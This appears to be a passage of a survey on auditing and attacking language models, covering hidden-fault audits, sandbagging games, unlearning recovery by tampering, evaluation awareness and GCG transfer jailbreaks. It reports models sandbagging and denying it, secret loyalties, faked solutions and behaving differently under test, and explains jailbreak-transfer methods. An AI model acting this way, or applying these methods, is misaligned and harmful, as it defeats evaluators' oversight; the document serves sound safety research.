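| Steering the model towards honesty | Ability to change activations | 22.3% |

The helper was a second language model that wrote many varied inputs and passed all the results to the agent. Without it, the same three techniques found the behaviour in only 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, no better than chat alone. The helper made up for the agent's poor use of its access to the model, without giving it any more access. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could use raw text continuation but had no helper, it never tried the technique.

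None of the five white-box tools did as well as these three. On the models that were easiest to audit, the white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that the white-box tools often produced relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. For example, one model had a planted habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into interpretable features, picked up features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the habit. Steering models towards honesty made the audits worse, because the steered models often produced false confessions and the agent wasted time on them.

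Evidence from inside the model helped when it suggested a subject that the agent would not have raised. Some models argued against AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. In one group of these models, the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs using chat alone, and in eight using the sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features about AI governance. But with two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15. No white-box tool helped the agent find another fault, uncritical praise for researchers from Anthropic. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then knew what to test, and found the fault in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

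The black-box tools lead partly because of how the researchers planted the faults. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Having these models continue raw text, which resembles that training, revealed the behaviour in more than 80% of runs. The other half learned from example conversations, and on those with the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a commercial model with an accidental fault. The result also depends on the agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use their tools better.

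An agent can only follow up on behaviour it has seen or thought of. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to serve one party's interests secretly, and only under certain conditions. The audits had several levels, each giving the auditors more information than the last. At the first three levels, neither fixed sets of prompts nor Petri, a program that holds long test conversations with a model and scores them, detected the loyalty. People who read Petri's conversations confirmed that the model never acted on its loyalty in them, so even perfect scoring would not have detected it. Detection rose only modestly at the fourth level, where auditors knew whom the model served. Telling them the conditions as well would have turned the audit into a direct request for the behaviour.

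Queries reveal much more about a system with few inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. They also made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a risk factor whose effect was reversed. GPT-6 Astra, which could only request predictions, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The researchers also gave Astra the weights of two clean networks, but this barely improved its descriptions of them. Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. Of all its reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed, mostly because the effect was real but small. A purpose-written script found all 24 flaws. Both the script and Astra's instructions covered the same three kinds of flaw, so the study does not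 show how well Astra would find an unexpected one.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, is a particular danger for capability tests because developers use them to decide which safeguards a model needs. Cywiński and colleagues mention a 2025 case in which OpenAI's o3 model deliberately did badly on a fictional safety test and then denied it.

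A wrong or weak answer from a sandbagging model looks like any other wrong or weak answer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could tell the difference. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to decide which were sandbagging. Two of the models underperformed unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. They did better with the trigger, which showed that they had been hiding their ability. The other three were harmless, so the blue team could not get a perfect score by accusing every model. The game of Marks and colleagues had no harmless models.

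The blue team had the weights throughout. In the first phase, which lasted 160 person-hours, it could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly and accused all three harmless ones of sandbagging. It reported that it was confident only one of the five should be deployed, but that model was a sandbagger.

The team lost mainly because it relied on prompts. It expected encouragement or worked examples in the prompt to improve a sandbagger's performance much more than a harmless model's. But the harmless models improved too, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task (the team tried Bible verses, among others), and one sandbagger improved less than a harmless model did. Different models also responded to different prompts, so comparing them with a model the team knew to be harmless didn't help.

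Transcripts also misled the blue team. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. It had also made two of the harmless models look suspicious by giving them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives or switching languages. The third harmless model was a weak one that the red team had padded to look larger, so the blue team expected more of it and mistook its ordinary failures for sandbagging.

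The activations contained better evidence. The team had trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to distinguish honest statements from deceptive ones. On one of the sandbaggers, the probes gave unusually high deception scores across many tests. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, and the team had no clean way to correct for this. The team therefore gave the probes little weight and wrongly concluded that the model was not sandbagging. As in AuditBench, deeper access produced useful evidence that the auditors could not turn into a correct conclusion.

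In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and was allowed to fine-tune the models. It trained them on a single correct solution to a test question and looked for unusually large improvements. The sandbagger that the team had earlier cleared improved sharply on several tests, and the team raised its estimate that this model was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. After the game, the researchers applied the same method to the other sandbagger, and its score on the relevant test rose by 35 percentage points.

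Fine-tuning restored the hidden ability in both sandbaggers, but it was less reliable for identifying sandbaggers because harmless models sometimes improved too. One harmless model gained ten percentage points on a set of difficult science questions. This ambiguity matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, since a higher score after fine-tuning is useful whatever made the first score low.

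Auditors would probably do better against a model that had learned to sandbag by accident, since the red team designed its models to defeat them. In a practice game where the red team made little effort to deceive, the blue team used transcripts to identify one of two sandbaggers and made no false accusations. The game may also overstate how well fine-tuning works, because a model trained to wait for a trigger may be easier to restore than one that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. Taylor and colleagues tested only one blue team and ten models across both games, so they give no general detection rate.

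### Altering a model to check a capability test

A low score can also mislead even when the model isn't sandbagging. Developers sometimes use unlearning, a form of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, and then test whether the knowledge is gone. If the test consists only of questions, it can't distinguish knowledge the model has lost from knowledge it still has but no longer expresses.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined what auditors miss in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Together with one model from earlier work, this gave them 65 versions. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model's activations or weights.

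In the version that best balanced forgetting and general ability, unlearning had cut the score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 70% to 26%, about what random guessing would give. The best of the five prompt attacks raised the score to only 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A tester limited to those prompts would have concluded that almost none of the knowledge was left, when nearly all of it was still recoverable.

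Two results suggest that the model did not recover mainly by relearning the material from the biology papers used in fine-tuning. The best tampering attack on the original model, before any unlearning, raised its score by only one percentage point. With six of the eight unlearning methods, a single training step on 64 examples regained more than 25 points, and that is very little training for learning a subject from scratch.

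Che and colleagues also tested whether evaluators could use tampering to anticipate the effects of prompts that nobody has discovered yet. They compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best prompt attack on each of 65 models, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 64. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A score after fine-tuning is therefore usually a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, but the exceptions show that it isn't a guaranteed upper limit.

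All the models in the experiment derive from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently. The 66% figure also overstates what people can extract with today's prompts from a closed model that customers can't fine-tune, but it is still relevant to a developer who has to plan for better prompts or stolen weights. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected many such attacks, and defences against them, in one toolkit with standard measures of harmfulness and general ability.

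### Models that recognise a test

An evaluation is informative only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would in ordinary use. A model that can tell when it is being evaluated might behave differently. When frontier models are shown a transcript and asked whether it comes from an evaluation, they can tell at rates well above chance, according to the research reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

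*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell from a model's activations whether it was under evaluation, in all six open models studied, which had between 7 and 49 billion parameters. At the best setting, the classifier's AUROC was above 0.7 for every model. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random test prompt higher than a random ordinary prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the Olmo models, where the researchers could compare stages of training, the signal was present before any training as an assistant, grew stronger during the first stage of that training, and then stayed about the same.

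Even partial recognition can undermine the statistics of a clean result. Suppose a model fails on a share p of prompts that it takes for real ones, but never fails when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share a of the test prompts. Its failure rate in the test is then

(1 − a)p

A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 independent prompts would normally report, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the model recognised 90% of the prompts as tests, only the other 300 provided information about its behaviour in use. The upper bound is then 1%, ten times as high, and the tester cannot make this correction without estimating the share of prompts the model recognised.

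Developers usually estimate how often a model recognises that it is being tested by examining its reasoning. A second language model reads the chain of thought and counts how often the first one remarks that it may be in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes this as the typical method in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model makes such remarks significantly more often than earlier models did. The count is only a partial measure, since a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

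Anthropic has also tried to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. It identified patterns in the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 that represent being under evaluation, weakened them, and repeated some of its safety tests. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and most other results changed little. Anthropic took this as some evidence that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than its evaluations suggest. It also offered a more reassuring explanation, that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. Weakening the patterns removed many of the model's remarks about being tested, but seems to have had less effect on recognition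 that the model did not express.

Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of that model's system card, suppression again increased cooperation with misuse and had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with suppression, Mythos Preview misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. These results, from the developer's own tests, suggest a smaller distortion than in the calculation above, where a model never fails a test it recognises.

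Studies of other models have found mixed evidence on how much recognizing a test affects a model's behavior. In some experiments, adding or removing remarks about being tested in a model's chain of thought changed how often it acted covertly. Similar experiments on open reasoning models found at most small effects on their answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also cites evidence that what a model learned about evaluations during training can make it behave more safely in them, even when its reasoning never mentions a test.

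An evaluator with only API access can do little about a model recognizing that it is being tested. The reasoning summaries that an API returns may leave out a passing remark about being tested. Asking the model whether a prompt looks like a test shows whether it can tell when asked, but not whether it had noticed on its own. Measuring or weakening this recognition in the model's activations requires white-box access.

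*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) concludes that clean results from black-box testing are no longer strong evidence of safety once models can recognise tests. It proposes that auditors train probes to predict from a model's activations whether it is being tested. If the probes' accuracy stays above chance, auditors would treat this as a warning sign however well the model behaves. But all six open models would trigger this warning, as would the early Olmo models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so it does little to separate dangerous models from safe ones. Auditors also need to know whether a model acts on the information that it is being tested. Anthropic tried to find this out with its suppression experiments.

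Without access to the activations, an evaluator's main remaining option is to make tests look more like ordinary use. The evaluator could send the same request once in an obviously artificial setting and once in a realistic one, and compare the replies. If the model behaves worse in the realistic setting, it may have recognised the artificial one as a test, or it may be reacting to some other difference between the prompts. If it behaves equally well in both, it may be safe, or it may have recognised both as tests.

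## How does a transfer attack work?

The strongest automated attacks on neural networks use gradients, which a tester cannot compute for a closed model. The tester can instead compute them on a surrogate model and hope that both models have the same weaknesses. Researchers first found such shared weaknesses in image classifiers.

### Shared weaknesses in image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. If f is the classifier, x the image, r the change and l the wrong label, the task is to

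minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

To a person, the altered images, called adversarial examples, looked almost identical to the originals.

Such a tiny change can also fool a network it wasn't made for, which suggests that it doesn't just exploit an accident of one network's training. The researchers tested this by splitting 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves. They made adversarial examples that always fooled a network trained on the first half, then showed them to a network of the same design trained on the second half. The second network misclassified 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% of images with a similar amount of random noise. When the researchers enlarged the changes, the figure rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the new size. Enlarged changes made for the second network fooled the first only 27% of the time.

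An attacker can also build a surrogate specifically for the attack. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, which returned only a label for each image. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had the classifier label them, and trained a surrogate network on the answers. They then made a new image from each existing one by changing it slightly in the direction that would most affect the surrogate's output, and had the classifier label the new images too. Each round doubled the collection, which reached 6,400 images after six rounds. They had first tried random noise, but the surrogate learned nothing useful from it. Finally, they used the surrogate's gradients to make adversarial examples and sent these to MetaMind.

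The target misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples, and 84.24% when the attack started with 150 digits from a standard test set. The substitutes were only 67% and 81% accurate, but a substitute only needs to have boundaries between categories in roughly the same places as the target. Papernot and colleagues found no strong link between a substitute's accuracy and how well its adversarial examples transferred.

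The method also worked with fewer queries and simpler substitutes. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, needed only 800 queries to make classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of their adversarial examples. The researchers had created all these target models through their own accounts, so they knew the task and the training data, but not how the services had trained the models. The task, recognising ten digits, was also far simpler than answering arbitrary questions.

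### The objective of greedy coordinate gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to chatbots with a method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG adds text, called a suffix, to the end of a request. Suppose an open model refuses to reveal endings, and a tester wants it to name the murderer. GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model as likely as possible to begin its reply by agreeing.

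Let x be the request, s the suffix and y the compliant opening. The quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

L(x, s) = −log p(y | x, s)

where p is the probability that the model begins its reply with exactly y. This is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, each given everything before it. If the opening has a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8. It falls to 0.7 at a probability of one half, and to zero if the opening is certain.

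The objective covers only the opening of the response because a full answer can be worded in many ways, and requiring one specific wording would make the search needlessly hard. Zou and colleagues found that a model that has started to comply usually continues. However, the target opening doesn't guarantee the result the attacker wants, since a model can begin by agreeing and then refuse, or name the wrong character.

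A suffix that works for one novel on one model is of little use elsewhere. To find one that works more widely, the researchers added up the losses over several requests and several open models:

minimise over s: Σₘ Σᵢ Lₘ(xᵢ, s)

Here i indexes the requests and m indexes the surrogate models. The researchers used 25 harmful requests. They used two sizes of Vicuna, a chat model trained on conversations with ChatGPT, as surrogates in two runs, and added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model, in a third.

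Finding the best suffix is harder than altering an image. A pixel's brightness can change slightly, and the gradient accurately predicts the effect of a small enough change. A suffix can change only by swapping whole tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of a swap. Trying every combination is impossible, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10^89 suffixes of 20 tokens. GCG therefore uses the gradient to choose promising replacements, computes the actual loss for a sample of them, and keeps the best.

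This works well on models whose gradients the attacker can see. In a test of making a model output an exact harmful sentence, GCG succeeded with 88% of the sentences on the smaller Vicuna and 57% on Llama 2, an open model from Meta with more safety training. AutoPrompt, the best earlier method, succeeded with 25% and 3%. A single suffix built for 25 requests on the same Vicuna model also worked on 98% of 100 new requests, and one built on Llama 2 worked on 84%.

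### Why several surrogates should help

A suffix can have a low loss because it exploits a weakness that many models share or because it exploits a peculiarity of the surrogate, and only the shared weakness is likely to exist in the target. We can write the loss on surrogate m as g(s) + hₘ(s), where g is the shared part and hₘ is peculiar to that model. The average over K surrogates is then

g(s) + (1/K) Σₘ hₘ(s)

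If the peculiar parts are independent and equally variable, the standard deviation of their average is 1/√K times that of a single one. An attacker who tries thousands of suffixes on one surrogate and keeps the best tends to choose one with an unusually favourable h, and this advantage disappears on the target. With four surrogates, the peculiar part of the average varies only half as much, so a low average is better evidence of a low g. However, the two Vicuna models learned from similar conversations, so their peculiar parts probably overlap, and averaging over them removes less than it would if those parts were independent.

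In the GCG run with four surrogates, the loss fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Success against closed models rose in the first half of the run but declined in the second, presumably because the suffix was increasingly overfitted to the surrogates.

Experiments on image classifiers give better evidence for using several surrogates. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studied targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. A jailbreak resembles a targeted attack because only compliance is useful to the attacker. Among five classifiers, examples built on one produced the chosen label on another at most 4% of the time. Examples built on four together produced it on the fifth 11% to 46% of the time, depending on which classifier was left out. The examples built on four classifiers contained larger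 changes, but this does not seem to explain the difference, since larger changes did not help with a single surrogate.

Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know. Clarifai returned a label close to their target label for 18% of the targeted images made using four networks and 2% of those made using one. The researchers themselves judged which labels counted as close.

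Transfer attacks on language models do not always need several surrogates. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that some GCG suffixes built using only one model and one request transferred to other models, though these were the best of 50.

### Results on five closed models in 2023

Zou and colleagues tried their suffixes on 388 new harmful requests. The closed models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) and GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314), two Anthropic models, and Google's PaLM 2. The model they label Claude-1 is claude-instant-1. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

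| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request with a plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG suffix built on Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| GCG suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
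| Success with at least one of these four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

(The paper's running text gives slightly different totals for two models, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.)

The plain instruction to agree barely worked, so the suffixes clearly did more than prompt for a compliant opening. Adding Guanaco to the surrogates raised the ASR on Claude-1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, which fits the argument for averaging, but on GPT-4 it fell from 34.5% to 29.1%. Joining the suffixes more than halved the ASR on PaLM-2 and also lowered it on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the long result and replied with a request for clarification.

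The columns measure success differently. The researchers set the GPT and Claude models to give their most probable reply and judged one reply per prompt. PaLM-2's replies varied randomly, so the researchers judged eight and counted a success if any complied. If every request were equally likely to succeed, a 5.4% chance per reply would produce the 36.1% in the table. The last row also uses a looser standard than the others, because each request had up to four attempts.

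It is not entirely clear how the researchers judged the replies. Their GCG paper counts a reply as a success if the model makes a reasonable attempt at the task, and notes that this may take human judgement. However, *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* (2024) cites the GCG paper as a precedent for a simpler rule, which counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, call the GCG paper's word-matching judge brittle and replace it with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content.

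Word matching can misclassify both failures and successes. If the tester asks for the murderer and the model talks about gardening instead, the reply counts as a success because it contains no refusal phrase. If the model apologises for the spoiler and then names the murderer, the reply may count as a failure because of the apology. Such errors may account for part of the 8.0% success rate recorded for GPT-4 without any attack.

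### Measuring transfer

The ASR on a closed model mixes the quality of the original attack with how well it transfers. Suppose a tester builds one attack for each of 50 novels, and 40 of them work on the surrogate. If ten of those 40 also work on the target and the other ten attacks fail there, the ASR on the target is 10/50, or 20%. The transfer success rate is

(attacks that succeed on both models) / (attacks that succeed on the surrogate)

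which is 10/40, or 25%. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow use this kind of rate for image classifiers, where they count the adversarial examples made to fool one model that also fool another. In their experiments with different types of digit classifier, it ranged from under 1% to more than 91%. A low ASR on the target with a high transfer rate means that the tester needs a better attack on the surrogate. If the transfer rate itself is low, a better attack on the surrogate may not help, and the tester may need a different surrogate. Authors do not always state which figure they report, and some use "transfer success rate" for the plain ASR on the target.

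Neither figure shows whether the attack was needed. A target that names the murderer whenever anyone asks will also do so when the question has a suffix. Meade and colleagues therefore report the ASR gain,

max(0, ASR with the suffix − ASR without it)

For the last row of the table, the gain is 84.8 percentage points on GPT-3.5, 38.9 on GPT-4, 47.9 on Claude-1, 2.1 on Claude-2 and 66.0 on PaLM-2. Only GPT-4's figure changes much. A fairer comparison would also give the unattacked request four tries, for example in four different wordings, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording alone can greatly change how likely a model is to comply.

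The formula replaces negative gains with zero, so an average over several suffixes can be misleading. If three suffixes change the ASR by +4, −6 and −4 points, the true average is −2, but the average of the reported gains is +1.3. The suffixes would then appear to weaken the target slightly, when overall they made it refuse more often.

### Vicuna as an accidental substitute

Zou and colleagues suggest that their attacks worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from GPT-3.5's answers. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation, and in research on images, attacks transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. Papernot and colleagues had to query MetaMind to build such a copy, but Vicuna's developers had already made one of ChatGPT for other reasons and published the weights.

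The table supports this explanation only in part. GPT-3.5 has by far the highest ASR in the last two rows. But the suffixes built on Vicuna alone did about equally well on GPT-3.5 (34.3%) and GPT-4 (34.5%). They did nearly as well on PaLM-2, where the attack had the advantage of eight replies. If imitation of GPT-3.5 were the main cause, we would expect a larger gap in that row.

To test this explanation, Zou and colleagues propose distilling Claude and GPT-4 in the same way and checking whether attacks built on the copies work better on the originals. They built suffixes on Llama models trained on Claude's outputs, and these suffixes had the highest average success against a set of black-box models. If the explanation is right, the suffixes should work especially well against Claude, but an average over many targets does not show whether they did.

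Input filtering may be another reason for the low figures on Claude. Zou and colleagues noticed that Anthropic's chat app seemed to filter some inputs before they reached the model, though the API did not. Differences like this, and the special treatment of PaLM-2, make the table a poor basis for ranking the five models.

The figures are also from 2023. The researchers warned the affected companies before publication and expected their published examples to stop working. Meade and colleagues soon found that GCG suffixes transferred inconsistently even between open models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that GCG texts built on a small Qwen model had an ASR below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. That study used the texts for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an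 AI agent reads, so its figures are not directly comparable with the 2023 ones.

### Transfer or direct search?

A tester without gradients can also attack the target directly. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, including both transfer and direct attacks. If a classifier returns a score for each label, an attacker can estimate the gradient by altering one pixel at a time and recording how the scores change. A 28-by-28 digit image has 784 pixels, so the simplest version takes at least 785 queries for one estimate, and an attack needs many estimates. Later methods are more efficient, but Suya and colleagues note that rate limits, the price of queries and the wish to avoid suspicion can restrict a direct attack.

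A search through text can take many queries. In the 2023 experiments, GCG tested 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 candidates for one request on one model. On a surrogate, these tests take only computing time, and Meade and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours for each suffix. Sending the same 256,000 candidates to a closed model at a tenth of a cent each would cost $256 for that one request. The replies would also have to include token probabilities, because the tester can't tell from a series of refusals which candidate came closest to working.

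A provider would probably notice long before the search ended, because every candidate contains the same harmful request. OpenAI, for example, can cut off organisations that keep sending high-risk requests. Direct search can be more efficient if a person or another language model rewrites the prompt after reading each reply, and it may then succeed after a handful of attempts. But each failed attempt is still a prohibited request that the provider can count.

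With a finished suffix, Zou and colleagues needed 388 queries to test 388 requests on a model that gave one reply each. Trying all four suffixes took at most 1,552. The provider can still detect these queries, and a filter may flag a suffix that looks like gibberish, but the provider doesn't see the failed attempts from the search for a suffix, because the tester ran them on a private copy of the surrogate. The drawback is that the tester can't use the target's refusals to improve the suffix, as someone searching directly on the target could.

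Many attacks combine the two methods. Suya and colleagues describe hybrid attacks that use a surrogate to find a good starting point for direct search, or use the target's answers to improve the surrogate, as in the attack on MetaMind. Zou and colleagues tried a simple combination on GPT-3.5. One of them spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed even with a suffix, and nearly all of these requests then succeeded. They didn't test reworded requests without a suffix, so the experiment doesn't show how much the suffix contributed.

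An evaluator may prefer pure transfer even when queries are cheap and the provider has promised not to close the account. Some real attackers get only one attempt, such as someone who plants a hidden instruction on a web page for a company's AI agent to read. They cannot adjust their text to the target's replies, so a transfer test matches their situation better than a direct search does. Transfer also lets the evaluator fix every prompt before the test and send the same set to several models, or to each new version of one model. With direct search, each model would face different prompts, and a higher ASR might only mean that the tester had searched harder or been luckier. However, a provider who sees the fixed prompts can train the next version to refuse them without removing the weakness they exploit.

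## When does an attack carry over to another model, and what does a failure to carry over show?

The 2023 results led people to believe that GCG suffixes were universal, meaning that a suffix built on one model would also jailbreak others. Meade and colleagues tested this in 2024 on 13 open models. They used the same three groups of surrogates as Zou and colleagues and built three suffixes on each group. They measured the ASR gain on the same requests they had used to build the suffixes, which was easier than a test on new requests.

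The mean gain was zero on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling. All three had gone through preference optimisation, a form of training that uses comparisons between better and worse replies. Six of the 13 models had safety training of this kind, and the suffixes did particularly poorly on them. The suffixes had some effect on two of the other models, MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but failed on OpenChat-3.5-7B, even though it had no such safety training.

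Meade and colleagues tested whether suffixes built on well-defended models transfer better. They built suffixes on each of the six preference-trained models and on three pairs of them, but these did not transfer consistently either. Even within the Llama 2 family, suffixes built on the smaller chat model failed on the larger one, and vice versa.

However, many of these suffixes barely worked on their own surrogates. Three suffixes built on the larger Llama 2 model raised its ASR by an average of only four percentage points. Two of the three suffixes built on both Llama 2 models together drew no harmful reply from either. A suffix that fails on its own surrogate can't test transfer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the two models share weaknesses that a stronger attack could exploit.

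The disagreement with the 2023 work is partly about what "universal" means. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They call transfer consistent only if a suffix works on a majority of the other models, and a method reliable only if most runs produce a good suffix. They don't deny that transferable suffixes exist, and an attacker needs only one. A security team therefore has to worry about the best attack, which an average over three suffixes doesn't describe.

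Meade and colleagues also made a copy of the smaller Llama 2 chat model by fine-tuning the base model on the chat model's replies. Across five test sets of plain harmful requests, the copy gave harmful replies 0.2% of the time on average, and the original never did. But GCG broke the copy within a few optimisation steps, while it took much longer to break the original and often failed. The copy had learned to refuse plain harmful requests without gaining the original's resistance to attack. A tester can therefore easily find attacks that work on such a copy, but they may not work on the original.

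### Strength on the source and similarity to the target

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for measurable quantities that predict when a jailbreak transfers. They applied 33 known jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 attack inputs. They sent each input ten times to 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

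From the ten scores s₁ to s₁₀ they computed two numbers for each input and model:

strength = (s₁ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = the largest of s₁, …, s₁₀

An input counted as successful on the target if the largest score across its replies was at least 0.5. For example, if an input gets a model to reveal the murderer in two of ten replies, and those two score 1 while the rest score 0, its strength is only 0.2 but it counts as a success. The idea is that a strong input, which works nearly every time on the source model, is more likely to work at least once on another model.

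The second predictor is the similarity of the two models' internal representations. Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its activations at the end of each prompt, about four fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. Two models are similar if they produce similar lists. The measure is

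(neighbour links that both models have) / (neighbour links that at least one model has)

If two models share n of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, the measure equals n/(200 − n). It is 0.33 with 50 shared neighbours and reaches 0.5 with 67. Few pairs of models exceeded 0.5. The measure uses only the lists of neighbours, so it can compare models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions. The researchers chose harmless prompts so that refusals would not affect the result.

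For each pair of models, they then calculated the AUROC, the probability that an input that succeeds on the target has a higher strength on the source than an input that fails on the target, and averaged it over both directions. Every pair with high similarity had a high AUROC. Pairs with low similarity varied, and strength still predicted success well in some of them. High similarity therefore looks sufficient for this kind of transfer, but not necessary.

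The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it grows stronger with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and four of the 15 pairs they form match models from the same family. Models in a family often share training data and methods, so it is hard to separate the effect of similar representations from the effects of other things the models share.

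An AUROC also measures ranking, not how often attacks succeed. Suppose only ten of the 10,329 inputs work on the target, and they are the ten strongest on the source. The AUROC is then a perfect 1, although the target resists 99.9% of the inputs. This score would be very useful for choosing which attacks to try but almost useless for estimating the target's ASR.

Correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues tried to increase the similarity of three pairs of models from different families. In each pair, they trained one model, the student, to imitate the other's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained the student on its own earlier refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means that the number of shared neighbours rose from about 44 in 100 to 59. Most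 of the increase came early in training.

Attacks that were strong on the student then did better on the model it had imitated, both for the fixed set of 10,329 inputs and for new GCG suffixes that the researchers built on the students before and after distillation. The imitated model had never received a harmful request, so a provider watching for jailbreak attempts would have seen only a large number of ordinary questions.

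The experiment supports the claim that imitation increases transfer, but it is weaker evidence that similarity itself does. Distillation changes much more about a model than its lists of neighbours, and the researchers acknowledge that the rise in transfer did not closely follow the rise in similarity. They also averaged only over inputs that were strong on the student, and that set can change as the student changes. Some of the improvement in transfer with the fixed inputs may therefore come from changes in which inputs qualified.

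All the targets were open models, and the researchers had access to their activations. A tester with an API account can measure an attack's strength on a surrogate but cannot compute the surrogate's similarity to a closed model without the closed model's activations. The tester could still try distillation, which needs only the target's replies. The models in the experiment had no external filters, and a filter could block an attack that would work on the model alone. Angell and colleagues recommend such safeguards because they think safety training alone cannot remove the weakness.

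### Attacks on strong and weak models

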